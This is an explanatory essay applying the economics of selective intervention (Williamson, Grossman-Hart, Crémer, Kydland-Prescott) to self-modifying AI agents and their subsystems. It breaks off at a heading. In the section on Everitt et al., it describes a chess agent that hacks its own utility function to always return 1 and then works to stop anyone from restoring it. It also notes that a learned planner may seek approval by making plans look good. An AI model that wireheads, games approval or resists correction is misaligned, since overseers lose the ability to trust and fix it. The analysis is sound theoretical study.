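# Can a self-modifying agent commit not to override its own subsystems?

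## What is the selective intervention problem?

The selective intervention problem is a puzzle in the economics of organization, which studies why firms exist and what limits their size. It arises when a firm buys one of its suppliers, tells the supplier's manager to carry on exactly as before, and promises that headquarters will intervene only when doing so produces a net gain. If headquarters could keep that promise, the merged firm would never do worse than the two separate firms had, and would sometimes do better. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that headquarters cannot make the promise believable. The manager therefore works differently from the day of the sale, and part of what made the supplier worth buying disappears.

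A similar relation can hold inside a single agent. A self-modifying agent can change its own code, goals or internal parts. One of these parts, or subsystems, might search for plans while another checks them for errors. The controller is the part that can overrule or rewrite the others, and its role is like that of headquarters in a firm. It overrides a part when it rejects the part's output, changes its inputs or rewards, or rewrites its code. Selective intervention, in a firm or an agent, means leaving a part alone except when stepping in produces a net gain. Whether a controller can credibly promise this to its parts depends on why the promise fails in firms, a problem economists have studied for four decades.

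### Firms, incentives and promises

Integration means that one owner runs activities that separate firms could run. It is vertical when one activity supplies the other, as when a carmaker buys the company that builds its car bodies. Every firm is integrated to some degree, but none completely, since every firm buys something from outside. Crémer (2010), in *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle*, gives the example of a restaurant kitchen, which integrates peeling with cooking if it peels its own carrots instead of buying them peeled.

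The usual reason for firms to integrate is that some equipment loses most of its value outside one relationship. Crémer borrows an example from Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian. An oil well in a desert, connected by pipeline to a single refinery, has nowhere else to send its oil, so once the pipeline is built, either side can hold out for a better price. A well on the coast avoids this problem because it can load its oil onto any tanker. A contract between the desert well and the refinery would help, but no contract can specify in advance what each side should do in every circumstance. A single owner of the well, pipeline and refinery doesn't have to bargain over the price.

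The drawbacks of integration are harder to see, and Williamson looked for them in incentives. An incentive is high-powered when the person who does the work keeps whatever his effort adds. The owner of a small supply firm who saves a thousand dollars is a thousand dollars richer. A manager on a fixed salary has a low-powered incentive, because somebody else keeps the saving. One advantage of low-powered incentives is that people on salary have little reason to resist when headquarters asks them to change their plans.

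Economists use "ex ante" for the time before the part has done its work and "ex post" for the time after. A commitment is an arrangement under which someone will later do what he would otherwise have reason not to do. It is credible when the people whose behaviour depends on it believe it and have good reason to. The search for credible commitments is old. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) mentions Mesopotamian tablets from about 1750 BC on which the parties to a treaty invoke curses on themselves if they ever break it.

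### Why not one giant firm?

In 1937 Ronald Coase asked why firms exist, given that markets can coordinate production. It proved just as hard to explain why a firm with some advantage over the market doesn't absorb all production.

Frank Knight suggested in 1921 that a business can grow too large for any manager to cope with its uncertainty. Williamson objected that a merger adds no uncertainty, because the two firms face the same world as before. The new owner can also leave each decision with whoever makes it best. The same objection applies to an argument Williamson made in 1967. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each from the previous person's copy, until it had become a recognizable cat. Williamson argued that reports and orders become distorted in the same way as they pass through many layers of management,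 so a large firm should lose control of its outer parts. But this follows only if the top manages everything, since an owner who leaves a supplier alone sends few messages that could be distorted.

By 1985 Williamson had reduced the puzzle to two moves. The merged firm runs the acquired part as the independent supplier did (replication) and intervenes only when doing so brings a gain (selective intervention). Replication guarantees that the merged firm never does worse than the separate firms did, and any gain from coordination, even one as small as pooled cash management, makes it strictly better. Since the same argument applies to every further merger, all production should end up in a single firm. No economy looks like this, so a step in the argument must be wrong.

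Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, set out the arrangement step by step so that a reader can look for the flaw. Firm A buys firm B and keeps B's former owner as manager of the new subsidiary. A then sets the transfer price, the price at which the subsidiary sells to its parent, equal to the price in the old contract. Finally, A pays the manager the subsidiary's entire profit. In theory, the manager has exactly the incentives he had as an owner.

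In his Nobel lecture, Williamson restated the arrangement as four promises. The buyer promises that the supplier will go on keeping its net receipts. The supplier promises to take due care of the machines, which the buyer now owns. The buyer also promises to use its authority whenever it expects a net benefit, and only then, and to report and share the gains honestly. Williamson argued that none of these promises is self-enforcing. They would hold only if there were an arbiter who was free to consult and knew everything that both sides knew, and no such arbiter exists. The problem is mostly about restraining the more powerful buyer, but the supplier's promise is needed because the weaker side has temptations too.

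### Why the promise fails

The most obvious gap is enforcement. An independent supplier and its customer can go to court over a late delivery or a faulty batch, but courts refuse to hear the same dispute between two divisions of one firm. Williamson called this legal regime "forbearance". Judges leave the firm to settle its internal disputes by fiat, or orders from above, except where the consequences fall on outsiders. Williamson (2005) wrote in *Why Law, Economics, and Organization?* that "hierarchy is its own court of ultimate appeal". A division manager who believes that headquarters has broken its word can appeal only to headquarters.

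This explains why a signed promise of restraint has so little force, but not why headquarters would want to break it. If nobody had a reason to break the promise, it would not need a judge to enforce it. Economists have proposed several possible motives.

#### Control of the assets

Grossman and Hart trace the problem to the nature of ownership, which they define as the residual right of control, or the right to decide everything about an asset that the owner has not explicitly given away by contract. Suppose a publisher and a printer agree on a certain number of copies of a book. A second print run then becomes profitable, but the contract doesn't cover second runs. The decision belongs to whoever owns the press, which is the publisher if it has bought the press from the printer.

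Almost by definition, an owner cannot commit to selective intervention. A binding promise would have to list the occasions when the owner may step in, but the owner's residual rights cover exactly the occasions that nobody managed to list.

Their formal model has two dates. At the first, two managers sign a contract that can settle only who owns what, and each then puts in effort or investment that no outsider could verify. At the second, the circumstances become clear and the managers bargain over what to do. Bargaining costs nothing, so they always reach the efficient decision. In the printer's case, the second run goes ahead whenever it is worth doing. Ownership still matters because it determines who can refuse, and therefore how much each manager gets. A manager who no longer owns his press expects to keep less of what his effort produces, so he puts in less.

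All of the damage here happens ex ante, when the manager adjusts his effort because headquarters has the power to intervene. The firm can therefore lose even if headquarters never makes a bad decision. In this account, the buyer also gains control only by taking it from the seller. Grossman and Hart conclude that a firm should buy another when the extra control improves the buyer's management by more than the lost control harms the seller's.

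Williamson stressed a cruder effect that selling the assets has on the supplier. A manager who keeps the profits of a plant but no longer owns it will run the machines hard and put off maintenance. Some New England manufacturers tried this kind of arrangement around 1900. The company provided floor space, machinery and raw materials, while "inside contractors" hired their own workers and received a negotiated price for each piece. The contractors neglected the equipment and delayed process improvements until after they had renewed their contracts. Owners who thought the contractors were earning too much tried to recover the money at renewal. The delay makes sense if a contractor expects any improvement he reveals to lower his next price.

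#### Control of the accounts

A division manager's share of the profits depends on the profits recorded in the books, which the owner keeps after a merger. The owner can reduce those profits without formally breaking any agreement, by lowering the transfer price or charging the division a larger share of common costs. An independent supplier can respond to a bad price by withdrawing his machines, but the division manager doesn't own the machines, and headquarters can reassign him if he refuses its terms.

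Michael Riordan made this the defining feature of integration in a 1990 essay that Crémer discusses, rejecting Grossman and Hart's focus on assets. Suppose a firm owns a specialized machine and leases it to an outside supplier. Grossman and Hart would call the two integrated because the firm owns the machine, but Riordan would call them separate because the supplier still runs its own internal management controls. His definition directly explains why incentives weaken after a merger. An owner who controls the measurement of performance cannot commit to pay a large reward for exceptional performance, because he will be better off adjusting the measurement. In Riordan's very simple model, the owner does this whenever he owes his subordinate anything. Integration gives the owner better information but necessarily removes his ability to commit.

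Sometimes headquarters breaks its promise openly, without adjusting the figures. Williamson cites a case from the economist Branko Horvat about a loss-making computer centre in a socialist enterprise. The enterprise's council introduced a scheme under which the centre's staff would share in any improvement over previous years. Nobody expected much, but a new manager proved exceptionally able and the results were spectacular. The council then declared the scheme inapplicable and distributed the surplus as it saw fit, and the centre later went back to making losses. Council members explained that they had not known the centre could do so well, and that its staff could not be allowed to earn more than everyone else.

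#### Lobbying

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts pointed out that when someone at the top has the power to intervene, subordinates will spend time and ingenuity trying to influence how that power is used. They call the resulting losses influence costs. These include the wasted effort, the bad decisions that lobbying produces, and the further distortions that come from trying to prevent lobbying.

Milgrom and Roberts argue, in a passage Crémer quotes at length, that a policy of ignoring all attempts at influence would not last. By the time the relevant information arrives, people at lower levels have already taken actions that they cannot reverse. Some interventions will then be good for the organization as a whole, and the centre will want to make them. Everyone below can foresee this, so they have a reason to lobby. This explanation is more uncomfortable than Riordan's because it applies even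 when the centre is not greedy and intervenes because that is the right thing to do at the time.

Pressure from inside an organization can undo a promise even when headquarters badly wants to keep it. Late in 1980 Tenneco, an American conglomerate with almost 100,000 employees, bought Houston Oil and Minerals, which had 1,200 employees and a reputation for aggressive exploration. Tenneco promised to run Houston as an independent subsidiary and offered its people special salaries and bonuses. But Tenneco also had to consider its other employees, and a vice president explained that the firm had to "apply the same standard of compensation to everyone". By October 1981 Houston had lost 34% of its management, 25% of its exploration staff and 19% of its production staff, and Tenneco could no longer keep it as a separate unit.

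#### Better information

*Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) gives the explanation that most clearly separates the problem from bad faith. It concerns a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it. (Here "agent" has only this narrow economic sense, and the principal corresponds to headquarters.) Crémer showed that a principal can get worse work out of an agent he can easily observe, because easy access to information makes some threats hard to carry out.

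Talent and effort both make a good result more likely. If the principal sees only results, a bad result makes the agent look untalented, so even a talented agent works hard to avoid one. If she can also observe talent directly, she can see that an agent is talented even after a bad result, and it would be foolish to penalize him. The agent anticipates this, so the threat of a penalty no longer makes him work. The threat remains credible in an arm's-length relationship, where the principal cannot observe talent directly.

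As Crémer later emphasized, nobody in this model abuses authority. The parties can revise their contract after signing it only in ways that do not hurt the agent, so the agent welcomes every change, and the promise fails because the principal is too reasonable. Crémer finds the same pattern in markets where a state-owned firm competes with private ones. Even if the state firm cares only about the general welfare, its presence can leave everyone worse off when it cannot commit in advance to a production policy.

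Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) reached a related conclusion about contracts in general. If the parties can commit never to renegotiate, making more facts observable can only help them, since their contract can use those facts. This no longer follows if they can renegotiate, because a fact revealed early may upset an arrangement that depended on its staying hidden. Crémer (2009), in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, found that giving the principal less information can also strengthen an agent's incentive to reveal what he privately knows.

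#### How strong is the evidence?

The theory is stronger than the evidence for it. Williamson rightly described his own cases as merely suggestive, since a merger can fail for many reasons. Tenneco's rivals, for example, were offering royalties on newly found oil that a large company would have struggled to match in any case. Firms also have little wish to publicize their broken promises.

Later work is mixed. In *More on Selective Intervention*, the organization scholar Nicolai Foss revisits his study of Oticon, a hearing-aid maker that experimented with a very flat, decentralized structure. Selective intervention by its managers made the experiment hard to sustain, as Williamson would have predicted. But Foss also reports newer research with Phillip Nell, Torben Pedersen and Michael Glock that fits the theory less well. They twice surveyed 528 subunits of a large European financial services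 firm, spread over 48 corporate functions and 13 countries. Subunits whose members shared the view that headquarters intervened often were better at implementing its strategy. Foss and his colleagues suggest that frequent, visible intervention becomes predictable, and that people may see it as guidance, whereas they would see a rare intervention as a sign of distrust.

The study covers one firm and reports an association. More importantly, it measured how well subunits carried out a strategy that headquarters had already chosen, while Williamson's argument concerns the effort people put into work headquarters did not choose, such as finding oil or improving a process. The study's result and Williamson's argument could easily both be true. The study does count against a careless version of the theory, in which every intervention does harm.

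### The principal stays in the game

By 2010 economists had proposed many answers to Williamson's puzzle, and Crémer argued that the successful ones have something in common. In the older theory of contracts, the principal offers a contract, and after that only the agent has decisions to make. In every successful answer to the puzzle, the principal also makes decisions after both sides have signed. She can use the assets, adjust the accounts, listen to lobbyists or act on what she has learned, so in effect the contract has to govern her future behaviour too.

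The argument for one giant firm is mistaken because the merger changes the supplier's situation, even if the contract's wording stays the same and the new owner tells the supplier to behave as if the merger had never happened. The supplier's best behaviour depends on what the owner will do later, and she now has options that she did not have before, or different reasons for using the ones she had.

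Auditing shows why it matters whether a principal can commit, a point Crémer credits a 1997 paper by Fahad Khalil with making clear to him. Suppose a contract lets the principal audit a supplier but cannot oblige her to audit with any particular frequency. If the supplier always reports honestly, auditing wastes money and the principal will stop, but then the supplier has no reason to be honest. The contract therefore has to give the principal a reason to audit as well as give the supplier a reason to tell the truth. Khalil found that this changes the best contract so that, in bad conditions, the supplier produces too much rather than too little, as in the standard theory.

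Crémer adds the reverse puzzle. Two independent firms that would gain from a merger could sign a contract to behave as if they had merged, so nobody should ever need to merge. This argument fails for the same reason as the original, because the contract does not remove the separate owners' powers to act after signing.

His diagnosis implies that good intentions are not enough, as his 1995 model shows, and neither is a better-worded promise. A solution has to take options away from the principal or change what she will want to do when the time comes. Companies sometimes do this by not buying another company outright. In 1984 General Motors bought only 11 percent of Teknowledge, whose expertise it wanted to use, and explained that buying the whole company would have killed the goose that laid the golden egg.

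### The problem in numbers

*Informal Authority in Organizations*, by George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy (1999), presents a small model that can be used to measure how much is lost when a boss cannot commit to leaving decisions to a subordinate. The subordinate looks for projects, and his boss decides whether to accept what he finds. She may tell him that the decision is his, but she keeps the power to overrule him.

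He searches with intensity *a*, a number between 0 and 1 that is also his chance of finding a project. Searching costs him *a*². An accepted project is worth 1 to him and either 1 or −0.5 to her, with equal chance. She learns its value to her before deciding whether to accept it. If he finds nothing or she rejects the project, the project payoff is 0 for both. These values are only illustrative.

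Suppose first that she rejects every project that would cost her money. Half of his finds survive, and each surviving project brings 1 to him and 1 to her. A find is therefore worth 0.5 to him on average, so he chooses *a* to maximize 0.5*a* − *a*². The marginal cost of search is 2*a*, and he stops where that equals 0.5, at *a* = 0.25. Their joint surplus, which is their combined gains minus the cost of search, is 0.25 × 0.5 × 2 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

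Now suppose she could bind herself to accept everything. A find is then worth the full 1 to him, so he maximizes *a* − *a*² and searches at *a* = 0.5. An average project brings 1 to him and 0.25 to her, so the joint surplus is 0.5 × 1.25 − 0.25 = 0.375. The commitment doubles both his search and the joint surplus.

| | Search | His payoff | Her payoff | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She rejects her losers | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
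| She is bound to accept every find | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

With these numbers, her payoff is the same in both cases, and he receives the whole gain. She would therefore want something in return for binding herself, such as a lower salary for him, agreed at the start. The joint surplus is the amount they can share.

She cannot get there without a binding arrangement. By the time he brings her a project, he has finished searching, and her decision can't change how hard he searched. If accepting the project would leave her 0.5 worse off and rejecting it loses her nothing, she will do better to reject it. This is called time inconsistency, because the plan that was best before he searched is no longer the best choice afterward. He can foresee this, so he searches at 0.25 whatever she has told him.

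Her rejections are also not selective intervention, which means overriding only when doing so produces a net gain. A project that costs her 0.5 brings him 1, so rejecting it destroys 0.5 of joint value. No override in this example produces a net gain, so if she promised to intervene selectively, she could never intervene.

Letting him pay her to accept projects she would otherwise reject repairs only part of the damage. Grossman and Hart allow this kind of bargaining. Suppose the two split the 0.5 equally whenever she would otherwise reject a project. She now accepts every project, which is the efficient decision once a project is found. But he keeps only 0.25 from each project she dislikes, so an average find is worth 0.625 to him, and he searches at about 0.31. The joint surplus is about 0.29, still short of 0.375, because he chose how much to search knowing that he would have to share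 the gains.

Even with a perfect promise, the surplus falls a little short of its maximum because he ignores the 0.25 that an average project brings her. If he took it into account, he would search at 0.625, and the surplus would reach its maximum of about 0.39. This shortfall is small compared with the loss from her overrides.

The example leaves out Crémer's explanation for the failed promise, in which a well-meaning principal undermines effort because she knows too much. That would need a different model. Here, a boss who cared about the joint surplus would accept every project without binding herself, so the loss comes entirely from the difference between her interests and his. The two also meet only once, so a reputation for restraint is worthless to her. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy focus mainly on the repeated version, in which that reputation can be valuable.

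## Does an agent that can rewrite its own parts face the same problem?

In the example of the boss and her subordinate, a boss who cared about their joint surplus would accept every project and would not need to promise anything. A single agent might seem to be in that position with its own parts, because its planner and error checker both work for it, unlike an owner and a manager, who are two people with separate bank accounts.

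Some economists doubt that an agent avoids this problem just because its parts belong to one body. Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo wrote for VoxEU that economists used to model a firm as a single player that turned inputs into output, and gained new insights once they studied the conflicts and private information inside it. They want to treat the individual the same way, because the brain's systems can also have conflicting objectives and restricted information.

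The selective intervention problem appears inside some self-modifying agents, including agents whose goals are benevolent and never change. But such an agent can also rewrite its parts' goals, a remedy that no headquarters has.

### Three conditions

The problem carries over if the part's work depends on whether it expects the controller to overrule it, the controller's best choice afterwards differs from its best plan beforehand, and the controller can still act on the later choice. If the part doesn't react to the prospect of being overruled, overruling it doesn't harm its work. If the controller would choose the same thing at both times, it doesn't need to commit. If it can't overrule the part, it can't break a commitment not to.

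Many parts do not react to being overruled. A routine that sorts a list, for example, takes the same steps whether or not the controller uses the list. But a part that learns from reward can react. Suppose a planner receives a reward each time the controller adopts one of its plans. If the controller rejects half of the plans, an hour of planning brings half as much reward on average, and learning will push the planner to do less of it. The planner doesn't have to understand the controller for this to happen. It "expects" to be overruled only in the sense that its behaviour has adapted to how often its plans are used. A part that can read the controller's code could react without learning, by working out what the controller will do.

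The controller faces the same gap between ex ante and ex post as the boss did, because it judges a plan only after the part has put in the effort.

Baker and colleagues start from the claim that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top. A controller that can rewrite its parts has an extreme form of this authority, because it can change the subordinate as well as the decision.

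A mind can have parts without having a controller. *Why Subagents?* describes an agent as a committee in which every member can veto a change. If one member always prefers pizza with pepperoni and another always prefers pizza with mushrooms, the committee will add a missing topping but never swap one for the other. Any consistent set of preferences over a finite number of possibilities can be represented this way. No member can overrule another, so such an agent doesn't need to commit not to override its subsystems.

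However, a veto protects only the status quo. In the numerical example, suppose the boss and the subordinate form a committee of two. If accepting a project counts as the change, she can veto every project that costs her money, and he searches no harder than before. But if projects go ahead by default, he can veto any attempt to stop one, so he searches twice as hard, just as he would if she had promised not to overrule him.

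### Why promises fail in firms, applied to agents

The reasons that economists give for broken promises in firms do not all survive the move inside an agent.

Like a division of a firm, a part of a self-modifying agent has no court to enforce a promise not to override it. The part has even less recourse than a division manager, who can resign and take his skills elsewhere.

In Grossman and Hart's explanation, which is based on control of the assets, the manager works less because he expects the owner to take some of what his effort produces. A part of an agent can work less for the same reason only if it pursues its own measure of success, as the planner does, and so has something of its own to lose.

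Control of the accounts matters less inside a learning agent than in a firm. A firm's owner gains by understating a division's profits because the manager's bonus comes out of the owner's money. A reward signal is only a number, so the controller saves nothing by making it smaller. The controller does save something when the reward is scarce, as memory and processing time are. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2014) models the brain as a coordinator that divides limited resources among systems, each with private information about how much its task requires. If such a coordinator took resources away from any system that revealed it could manage with less, every system would have a reason to overstate its needs, much like the reason the inside contractors of New England had for hiding their improvements.

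The problem of lobbying also applies to any part that learns from the controller's approval. Training will favour whatever wins approval, and a planner can often win it more easily by making its plans look good than by making them better.

In Crémer's explanation, the boss knows too much to carry out the threat. A controller that can read a part's code has almost the opposite of an arm's-length relationship with it. It will see that a failed search was bad luck, and it will have no reason to penalize a part it knows is capable. But it may also be able to see how hard the part worked, in which case it could reward effort directly and wouldn't need the threat. The problem is therefore worst when the controller can observe a part's ability but not its effort.

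### The case that there is no problem

The best argument for dismissing the problem is that an intelligent system would generally preserve its own goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued this in 2008, on the grounds that a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions keep working towards it. If so, an agent's later choices will serve its earlier goals, and it has no need to guard against them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalised the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

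In their model, the agent acts in the world at each time step and also chooses the policy that will select its next action. A policy is a rule that maps the agent's past actions and observations to an action. If the agent chooses the policy it already has, it has not modified itself. The environment then returns a percept, which is what the agent observes. A utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores, but discounts later ones by multiplying by a factor γ, smaller than 1, for each step of delay. The highest possible total is therefore 1/(1 − γ).

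The agent can make essentially any modification at any step. No real system has this much freedom, but a guarantee that holds for such an agent also holds for less capable ones.

The three kinds of agent differ in how they evaluate the future.

| Agent | Scores the future with | Predicts its future actions from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have by then | Its current policy or its future one | Gives itself a utility function that is always satisfied |
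| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | Doesn't care whether it modifies itself, and may do damage by accident |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | The policy it will have by then | Makes only harmless modifications |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the hedonistic agent with a chess program that receives reward for winning. The program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it submit a command in place of a move, and it uses the command to make its utility function always return 1. Its future is perfect according to the new function, so its only remaining goal is to prevent anyone from changing the function back.

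An ignorant chess program has no such incentive. But it predicts its future moves from its present policy, even if it is about to replace that policy, so it cannot distinguish harmless modifications from ruinous ones. A realistic program predicts that it would stop trying to win after the change. That future scores poorly by its present goal, so it leaves its utility function alone.

Theorem 16 in the paper makes this exact. Let Q₁(h, a) be the total that the agent can expect, by its original utility function, if it takes action a after history h. Let π₁ be the agent's original policy and πₜ the policy it has at step t. If π₁ is optimal and the agent is realistic, then at every step that the agent actually reaches,

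Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)).

No matter how many times the agent has rewritten itself, its current policy chooses an action that serves the original goals just as well as the one its first policy would have chosen.

The proof works forward one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted well so far and considers a new policy that would act badly after some possible percept. The agent gives every percept some chance of occurring, so installing this policy has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the original, and an agent that chooses optimally won't install it. The same reasoning then applies at the next step.

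If the controller is a realistic agent, it will rewrite or overrule a part only when the result is at least as good by its original goals. It will not later abandon a plan for something those goals rank lower. A promise of restraint would add nothing, because the controller already restrains itself whenever restraint is worthwhile. Everitt and colleagues describe the good performance of realistic agents as "nearly tautological", given how they define these agents.

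### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes modification independence, which means that the chance of each percept may depend on what the agent has done in the world, but not on which policies it has installed in itself. Everitt and colleagues treat this as mainly a technical assumption and call it reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. The assumption is harmless in chess, where the opponent responds to the agent's moves and can't see the code that produced them.

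The assumption fails for an agent whose parts react to its policy. In the numerical example, the controller would be the boss, a part that searches for projects would be the subordinate, and the percept would be the arrival of a project. The chance that a project arrives is 0.5 if the controller's policy is to accept every project, and 0.25 if its policy is to reject any project that leaves it worse off. The controller's actions in the world are the same in both cases, so the chance depends on the policy itself, which violates modification independence.

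The proof breaks down at the point where the agent refuses a policy that would later act badly. That refusal makes sense only if the rest of the future stays the same. With a part that reacts, a policy that accepts a bad project tomorrow may bring in more good ones today. By its original goals, the agent could then do better with a policy that will sometimes make a choice that those goals would reject at the time. Whether such a policy would survive the agent's next chance to rewrite it is the commitment problem again. (Updateless policies, which follow a rule chosen from an earlier standpoint, are one proposed answer.)

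Theorem 16 is still correct for the agents it describes. A controller whose parts are sorting routines satisfies the assumption, so the argument that there is no problem holds for that controller.

The theorem also requires the agent to choose perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps modification independence but allows small errors. It considers an agent whose choices are worth at most ε less than the best available, measured from the start. If the agent can modify itself, the expected loss at step t, measured from that step onward, can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

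This happens because the agent, evaluating from the start, discounts a loss at step t by a factor of γᵗ⁻¹. An agent that tolerates a small loss now will therefore also tolerate a large one later. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the permitted loss reaches about 0.1 by step 23 and the maximum of 10 by step 67, when the agent may have lost everything it could still have achieved.

By contrast, small errors in knowledge cause a limited loss that does not grow with time. An agent that optimizes perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 with the same numbers. Agents with slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong discount factor also have a fixed limit, though the formulas differ. All these agents keep choosing what is best by their own nearly correct standards, and they have no reason to make those standards worse.

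These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that every such agent will decline this badly. Still, their result is a separate reason to limit self-modification, even in an agent whose parts never react to anything. The agent itself may not recognize this reason, because it never loses more than ε by its own discounted measure. The decline therefore matters mainly to people who care about the distant future and gave the agent a discount factor only to make its calculations manageable.

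### Stable, benevolent goals are not enough

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a government can get a worse overall result by making the best decision at every moment than by following a rule. This can happen even if the government wants what everyone agrees is best, never changes its mind about what that is, and understands the effects of its actions. It happens because people try to anticipate what the government will do and adjust their behaviour to it.

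One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once houses are there, though, protecting them with dams and levees is worth the cost. People would stay away if they knew the government would never build the levees. But they know it will build them once there are houses to protect, so they move in, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

Patents are a closer analogy for a part that searches for projects. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everybody use it freely. A government that always did this would make the best decision about each existing invention, but there would be fewer inventions.

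Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" after Twenty-Five Years*, explains why the result surprised people. Complaints about government are easy to understand when the ruler is a greedy despot or when citizens want different things, but Kydland and Prescott found a problem even when households are identical and the government takes the whole future into account. The problem arises because nothing makes tomorrow's government consider how expectations of its decisions affect what people do today.

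Kydland and Prescott's two-period version shows where the loss comes from. Let S be the total that everyone agrees to maximize, π₂ the government's later decision, and x₁ what people do beforehand. Once people have acted, x₁ is fixed, and the government adjusts π₂ until further changes no longer improve S. A government that could choose π₂ in advance would also count an indirect effect:

(change in x₁ caused by π₂) × (change in S caused by x₁).

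The best later decision matches the best advance plan only if this product is zero. The first factor is zero when people, or an agent's parts, do not react to what they expect, which is the case Theorem 16 covers.

The example in the previous section needs a larger loss to illustrate this point. There, a bad project lowers the boss's payoff by only 0.5, so a boss who cares about the joint surplus never wants to reject it. Suppose instead that a bad project lowers the controller's payoff by 1.2 and still raises the part's payoff by 1. Accepting it then lowers the joint surplus by 0.2. Inside an agent, the part's payoff could stand for progress on its portion of the goal, such as speed, and the controller's payoff for the effect on everything else. The joint surplus is then the agent's whole goal.

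If the controller accepts every project, the part searches at 0.5. A good project adds 2 to the joint surplus and a bad one subtracts 0.2, for an average of 0.9, so the joint surplus is 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.2. If the controller rejects the bad projects, the part searches at 0.25 and the joint surplus is 0.25 × 1 − 0.0625 = 0.1875, so accepting every project is the better policy.

But when a bad project arrives, the search is already over. Rejecting the project saves 0.2, so a controller that cares only about the joint surplus will reject it. This is selective intervention in the strict sense, since every override produces a net gain. Yet a controller that always kept a promise to intervene only when it helps could still end up with less than if it had never intervened.

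The effect is small, however. This benevolent controller loses 0.0125, or about 6% of what it could have had, whereas the self-interested boss in the original example lost half. The effect also appears only when the loss from a bad project is between 1 and 1.25. Below 1, a benevolent controller is content to accept everything. Above 1.25, bad projects do so much harm that rejecting them is the better policy even beforehand. Other numbers would widen or narrow this range, but good intentions clearly remove most, though not all, of the problem here.

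### Rewriting the part's motives

The second factor in Kydland and Prescott's product is the effect of earlier behaviour on the total. This factor is also zero if people already choose their behaviour to maximize the total, because no small change in what they do can then improve it. A government can't arrange this, because even if it wants the best for everyone, each household decides where to live with its own interests in mind. Headquarters can't either, because it has to take a manager's motives more or less as it finds them.

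In a self-modifying agent, the controller can rewrite the part so that it values the joint surplus instead of its own payoff. The controller still rejects bad projects, but this no longer conflicts with what the part values, because a bad project would lower the joint surplus. Half of the part's finds are accepted, and each of those is worth 2, so the average find is worth 1. The part searches at 0.5, and the joint surplus is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

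| Bad projects cost the controller 1.2 | Search | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Part values its own payoff; controller rejects bad projects | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Part values its own payoff; controller must accept everything | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Part values the joint surplus; controller rejects bad projects | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The rewritten part searches as hard as one with a binding promise, and the controller still avoids every bad project. No arrangement could do better with these numbers, and this one requires no commitment.

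The rewrite doesn't have to be complete. If the part gives the controller's payoff a fraction *w* of the weight it gives its own, it searches at (1 + *w*)/4. The joint surplus passes 0.2 once *w* exceeds about 0.11, so in this example a little concern for the rest of the agent produces more surplus than an unbreakable promise to a selfish part.

The ability to rewrite its own parts is the most important difference between an agent and a firm, and it probably removes the problem for many parts. If a part exists only to serve the agent's overall goal, and the controller can express that goal in the part's terms, the obvious solution is to give the part that goal.

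Rewriting the part works less well when the controller itself cares about only some of what matters, because changing the part's motives makes it work harder but doesn't improve the controller's decisions. In the original example, a bad project means a loss of only 0.5, but a self-interested controller rejects it anyway. Rewriting the part raises its search to 0.5, but the controller still rejects half of what the part finds, and the joint surplus is 0.25. A binding promise to the part, without rewriting it, would yield 0.375. Beating that would require rewriting the controller as well, which would bring the joint surplus to about 0.39.

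### When a part should stay different

Rewriting a part is the most drastic way to override it. Some parts are useful to the agent because their aims or opinions differ from the controller's, and a rewrite would remove that difference.

#### Honest reports

A part may have information that the controller can't observe directly. Brocas and Carrillo (2005), in *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization*, modelled this with two brain systems: a planning system, which they associate with the prefrontal cortex, and a myopic system, which they associate with the paralimbic cortex and which values only immediate gratification. In the model, a person works and consumes at two dates, and savings earn interest. The planning system takes both dates into account and can restrict what the myopic system does, but only the myopic system has information about how much consumption is currently worth.

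If the planning system could see this value, it would require as much work as possible at the first date, because early savings earn interest. It would allow more consumption when the value was high, and the amount of work would not depend on the amount of consumption. This arrangement fails because the planning system can't see the value. The myopic system would always act as if the value were high, because it favors consumption now and ignores the later consequences.

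The best restriction therefore ties consumption to work, as Brocas and Carrillo (2008) report in the published version of the paper. Brocas and Carrillo (2006) summarized the rule as "work more today if you want to consume more today". Work is immediately unpleasant, so the myopic system will accept more of it only if consumption really is worth more. In a variant where the myopic system's motives are biased, the best rule is a simple cap on consumption.

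The rule produces honest reports only if the planning system commits to following it. Suppose the myopic system chooses little work and little consumption, which reveals that the value is low. The planning system would then like to keep consumption low but demand the maximum amount of work. If it could do this, the myopic system would have no reason to reveal a low value.

In 2005 Brocas and Carrillo noted evidence that the two systems conflict and have limited access to each other, but none yet for the hierarchy or for giving the private information to the myopic side, which were modelling choices. A self-modifying agent may also have options that the brain lacks. If its controller can read the value from the part's memory, it needs neither the rule nor the commitment. The model applies to parts whose knowledge the controller cannot easily decode, which can happen with a large learned network.

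#### Checks and dissent

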